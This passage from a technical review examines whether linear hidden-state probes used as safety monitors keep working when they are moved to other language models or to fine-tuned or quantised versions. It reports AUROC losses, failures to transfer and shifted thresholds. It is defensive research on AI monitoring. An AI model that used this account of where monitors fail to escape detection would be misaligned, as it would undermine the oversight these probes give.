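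|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 1) | 3 | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 |
| Harmful | (3, −1) | 3 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Safe | (−3, 1) | −3 | (−1, −3) | −1 | −3 |
| Safe | (−3, −1) | −3 | (1, −3) | 1 | −3 |

The probe is perfect on A, but the copied weights have an AUROC of 0.5 on B. We can find the rotation by running neutral sentences through both models. If one sentence gives (1, 2) in A and (−2, 1) in B, and another gives (2, −1) in A and (1, 2) in B, these two pairs determine the rotation. Applying it to the probe's weights turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the probe is then perfect on B without anyone having labeled B's responses.

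Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, copied response-safety probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and number of layers. The copied probes had an average AUROC of 0.497, about the same as random guessing.

If the widths differ, a matrix M and a list of constants c can translate B's states into A's, so that h_A ≈ M·h_B + c. Putting this into A's probe gives

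w·(M·h_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b).

The result is an ordinary linear probe for B with weights Mᵀw, so it takes no more compute to run than any other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this rule and notes that the probe can work on B only to the extent that both models represent the concept along directions that the map matches up.

### Four things that can carry over

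"Transfer" can mean four different things, which need different amounts of work on the new model.

| What carries over | What the new model needs |
|---|---|
| The weights, unchanged | Nearly the same hidden states as the old model |
| The weights, after a mapping | Unlabelled text that both models have processed |
| The training labels | Hidden states for the labelled text, and a newly fitted probe |
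| The training recipe | A newly fitted probe, and possibly new responses and labels |

### "Train Once, Transfer Where?"

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) reports the broadest test of mapped weights. The test used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which give 30 ordered pairs of an old and a new model.

For each pair of models, Alpman and Altun ran both on the same 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They took the hidden state at the last token, from a layer about 60% of the way through each model, and subtracted that model's average. They then used orthogonal Procrustes to compute the rotation that brings one model's states closest to the other's. The rotation may include reflections, but it cannot stretch or shrink any direction it maps.

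They transferred two kinds of linear probe between models. The mean-difference probe uses the difference between the two classes' average hidden states, as Schwarz's probe did, and the logistic probe uses standard logistic regression. The table shows median AUROCs for the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models.

| Task | Mean-difference, trained on new model | Mean-difference, transferred | Logistic, transferred |
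|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HH-RLHF) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Harmful requests (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Hard maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |

The 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo gave similar results. The mean-difference probe probably transfers better because it relies more on directions in which hidden states vary a lot, and these match much better between models. Logistic fitting also puts weight on directions with little variation, which can help on the original model but hurt on the new one. The best probe for one model is therefore not always the one that transfers best. On TruthfulQA, the last step towards a pure mean-difference probe lowered AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 on the model the probe was trained on, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.82 after transfer.

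### Why a closer fit transferred worse

Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps, including regression and neural networks. On sentences not used for fitting, these maps matched the two models' states more closely than the rotation did, with a cosine similarity of 0.66 to 0.71 against 0.60 (1 would be a perfect match in direction). But mean-difference probes transferred with these maps did worse than those transferred with the rotation, with a typical AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 against 0.88.

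With 20,000 sentences instead of 600, the flexible maps still fitted better and the rotation still gave the best probes, at 0.89, so the earlier result was not due to having too few sentences.

This is probably because neutral sentences barely vary in some of the directions a probe uses. Suppose the states of neutral sentences have a variance of 100 along a topic direction and 0.25 along a harm direction. A map that reproduces the topic direction and deletes the harm direction still captures 99.75% of the variance, but no probe could detect harm in the mapped states.

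Measurements on the real models fit this explanation. The quarter of directions with the most variance accounted for 97.3% of the variance in the SQuAD sentences, but the other three quarters held 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared weights and 40% of the MATH-500 probe's. One regression map shrank the quarter with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most, whereas a rotation doesn't shrink any direction.

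The choice of sentences mattered more than their number. A mix of 600 texts with prose, code, dialogue and ten non-English languages did about as well as SQuAD on the four main tasks. A harder test used probes trained on one collection of prompt-injection attacks to detect attacks in another. On that test, the mix raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89 and beat 5,000 SQuAD sentences. Including partial responses in the mix would make sense for a harm probe.

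### False alarms after the transfer

AUROC understates the difference between the two kinds of probe. Alpman and Altun set each threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on half of XSTest's safe prompts and checked it on the other half. The next table shows the share of unsafe prompts the probes flagged.

| Probe | Trained on the new model | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | 86.0% | 81.1% |
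| Logistic | 80.5% | 50.7% |

The transferred mean-difference probe did about as well as a logistic probe trained on the new model. It was also more dependable than the transferred logistic probe, catching 78% to 85% in the middle half of the pairs, compared with 29% to 63%.

These results depend on which safe prompts are used to set the threshold. When Alpman and Altun instead set the 5% threshold on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection collection, the transferred mean-difference probe flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. A probe trained on the new model flagged 27%, so most of the excess came from the change of topic (see the previous section) rather than the change of model.

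Mapping also saves only a small amount of labelling. The transferred probe did about as well as one trained on at most 4 labelled examples from the new model on XSTest, 19 on HH-RLHF and 57 on MATH-500. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available, which leaves mapping for cases where the texts are private or gone.

### When the label depends on the model

All these probes scored prompts before the model had written anything. A prompt is equally harmful whichever model receives it, but the risk that a partial generation will become harmful depends on how the model would continue it.

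In one of Alpman and Altun's tasks, the probe had to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Moving the probe to another model lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-difference probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic ones. On one subset of prompts, almost all of the mean-difference probe's loss arose because the two models behaved differently, so the old labels were wrong for the new model. Across all prompts, this explained only about a third of the loss, and a mismatch in direction explained the rest.

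Bakker and Louizos tested probes on each model's own responses, labeled by Llama Guard 3. They described each hidden state by its angles to the states of 600 fixed prompts, called anchors, so they didn't have to fit a map. A rotation leaves these angles unchanged, so a probe trained on the 600 numbers can run on any model that has processed the same anchors. On Alpman and Altun's prompt tasks, this method's AUROC was 0.11 to 0.19 lower than the rotation's.

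| New model | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Other models in the original group of six | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The last three models come from families that were not used to train or select the probes. Their BeaverTails figures are uncertain because only 1% to 5% of their responses were unsafe. Still, a probe that transfers well within one group of models may be nearly useless on another. A transferred probe can even rank responses slightly worse than chance. The BeaverTails probe had an AUROC of 0.43 when transferred from Mistral to Llama, but 0.83 from Llama to Mistral.

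In the test closest to scoring unfinished responses, probes predicted from the first 128 tokens of a mathematics solution whether the final answer would be correct. Transferred probes reached 0.780 within a group of four models, as good as ordinary linear probes trained on the new model. They reached only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, even though its hidden states contained the needed information, since a probe trained on that model reached 0.787.

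### Reusing the labels or the recipe

Training labels are easier to transfer between models than a probe's weights, as long as the labels are attached to text rather than token positions. Models split text into tokens differently, so the twelfth token may fall in the middle of a sentence for one model and after it for another. Kavumba and colleagues attached StreamGuard's risk targets to text prefixes and used them to train detectors based on Gemma and Qwen models. The next table compares two one-billion-parameter detectors on the same 813 unsafe responses as before and on safe responses that contain alarming words.

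| | Llama 3 1B | Gemma 3 1B, transferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in time | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| Flagged late | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Missed | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| False alarms on safe responses | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The labels clearly still worked when used with a different model. However, the Gemma detector missed fewer harmful responses only because it flagged more of them late, and it caught no more in time. Good labels also don't make up for a weak model, since a Gemma detector with 0.3 billion parameters raised false alarms on 11.6% of the safe responses.

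A developer could train a hidden-state probe on StreamGuard's labels by running the labelled text through a new model. But those labels describe the future risk of the four models that generated StreamGuard's rollouts, not that of the new model.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes separate probes for 29 open models from ten families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and GLM. Ant Group trained them all with the same method, and they produce the same kinds of score, but each probe's weights are fitted to its own model's hidden states. This avoids the mapping problem, and the number of releases shows that the work is manageable. Accuracy can still differ between models, as it did between the two Ling-3.0 versions on freely written text.

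### Fine-tuned, updated and quantised versions

A new version of the same model is an easier case, because it starts from the old weights. Quantisation stores those weights with fewer bits to save memory. Fine-tuning trains the model further, often with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. QLoRA does the same on top of a quantised model.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Each probe read the last token of the prompt to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations or requests that a model should refuse. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample.

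| Update | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation therefore barely harms the ranking, and *NeuroFilter* (2026) also found that its privacy probes worked about equally well at 4, 8 and 16 bits. The effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for requests to refuse.

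In Duan's tests, harmful-request probes lost a median of only 0.024 AUROC when moved to another model, but at a 1% false alarm rate they caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful requests. Search needs probes on responses, which lost more than probes on prompts in a small comparison of 12 cases (0.08 on average, compared with 0.03).

Other studies found much smaller losses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied probes trained on four base models, unchanged, to chat and reasoning models trained from the same bases. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's score changes only when the hidden state moves along the probe's weight vector, so part of the rotation may not have affected the scores. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) reports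 that a probe for errors in tool calls had an AUROC of 0.986 on the checkpoint it was trained on and 0.982 on the next one. Changing the dataset lowered AUROC far more, to between 0.71 and 0.77.

The choice of task explains some of the disagreement, since Duan's most stable probe also used XSTest, but not all of it. Bakker and Louizos found that XSTest probes' scores fell by 0.05 to 0.10 after they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on refusals. The layer also matters. When *NeuroFilter* applied probes trained on Qwen2.5 7B to its chat version, accuracy fell at most layers but stayed steady at several later ones.

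Even when a probe still ranks examples well on a new model, its scores can shift. On the reasoning models, the transferred base-model probes flagged 38% to 68% of harmless but alarming prompts, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to play 30 different characters left the direction of a truth probe largely intact but lowered its average logit from −0.89 to −1.24. That shift would turn a score of 0.50 into 0.41. Some of it may reflect a real change in the model, but a fixed threshold would be miscalibrated either way.

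Probes damaged by a model update can usually be repaired. Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models still encoded the information, but differently. Using unlabelled text to map the new hidden states back to the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard for a repair was lenient (recovering half the loss or passing 0.70 AUROC), but the harmful-request probes returned to their original level of about 0.95.

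### What to recheck when the model changes

| Change | Old weights | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Usually safe to keep | The threshold, and a sample of the ranking |
| Fine-tuning or a new checkpoint | Keep only after a test | Ranking, threshold and rollouts |
| A different model | Retrain, or map if the training texts are gone | All of these, plus the layer and token positions |

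Rollouts from the new model are needed because the risk that an opening leads to harmful text may have changed. Suppose safety training lowers that risk from 0.30 to 0.05 for one opening but barely changes its hidden state. The old probe will still score the opening at about 0.30. Only rollouts can reveal this error, and no mapping between the two models' hidden states can correct it.

The ranking test should compare branches that the new model writes for the same prompt. None of the experiments in this section did this, so even the good results are weak evidence that a search would still choose well. A test with 50 prompts, ten branches per prompt and eight rollouts per branch takes 4,000 rollouts. It would also detect a reversed ranking like the one from Mistral to Llama.

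Calibrating the threshold requires safe responses from the new model to the kind of prompts that the search will use. Limiting false alarms to 5% again requires at least 59 of these responses. If the old probe fails either test, the labelled rollouts can serve directly as training data for its replacement.
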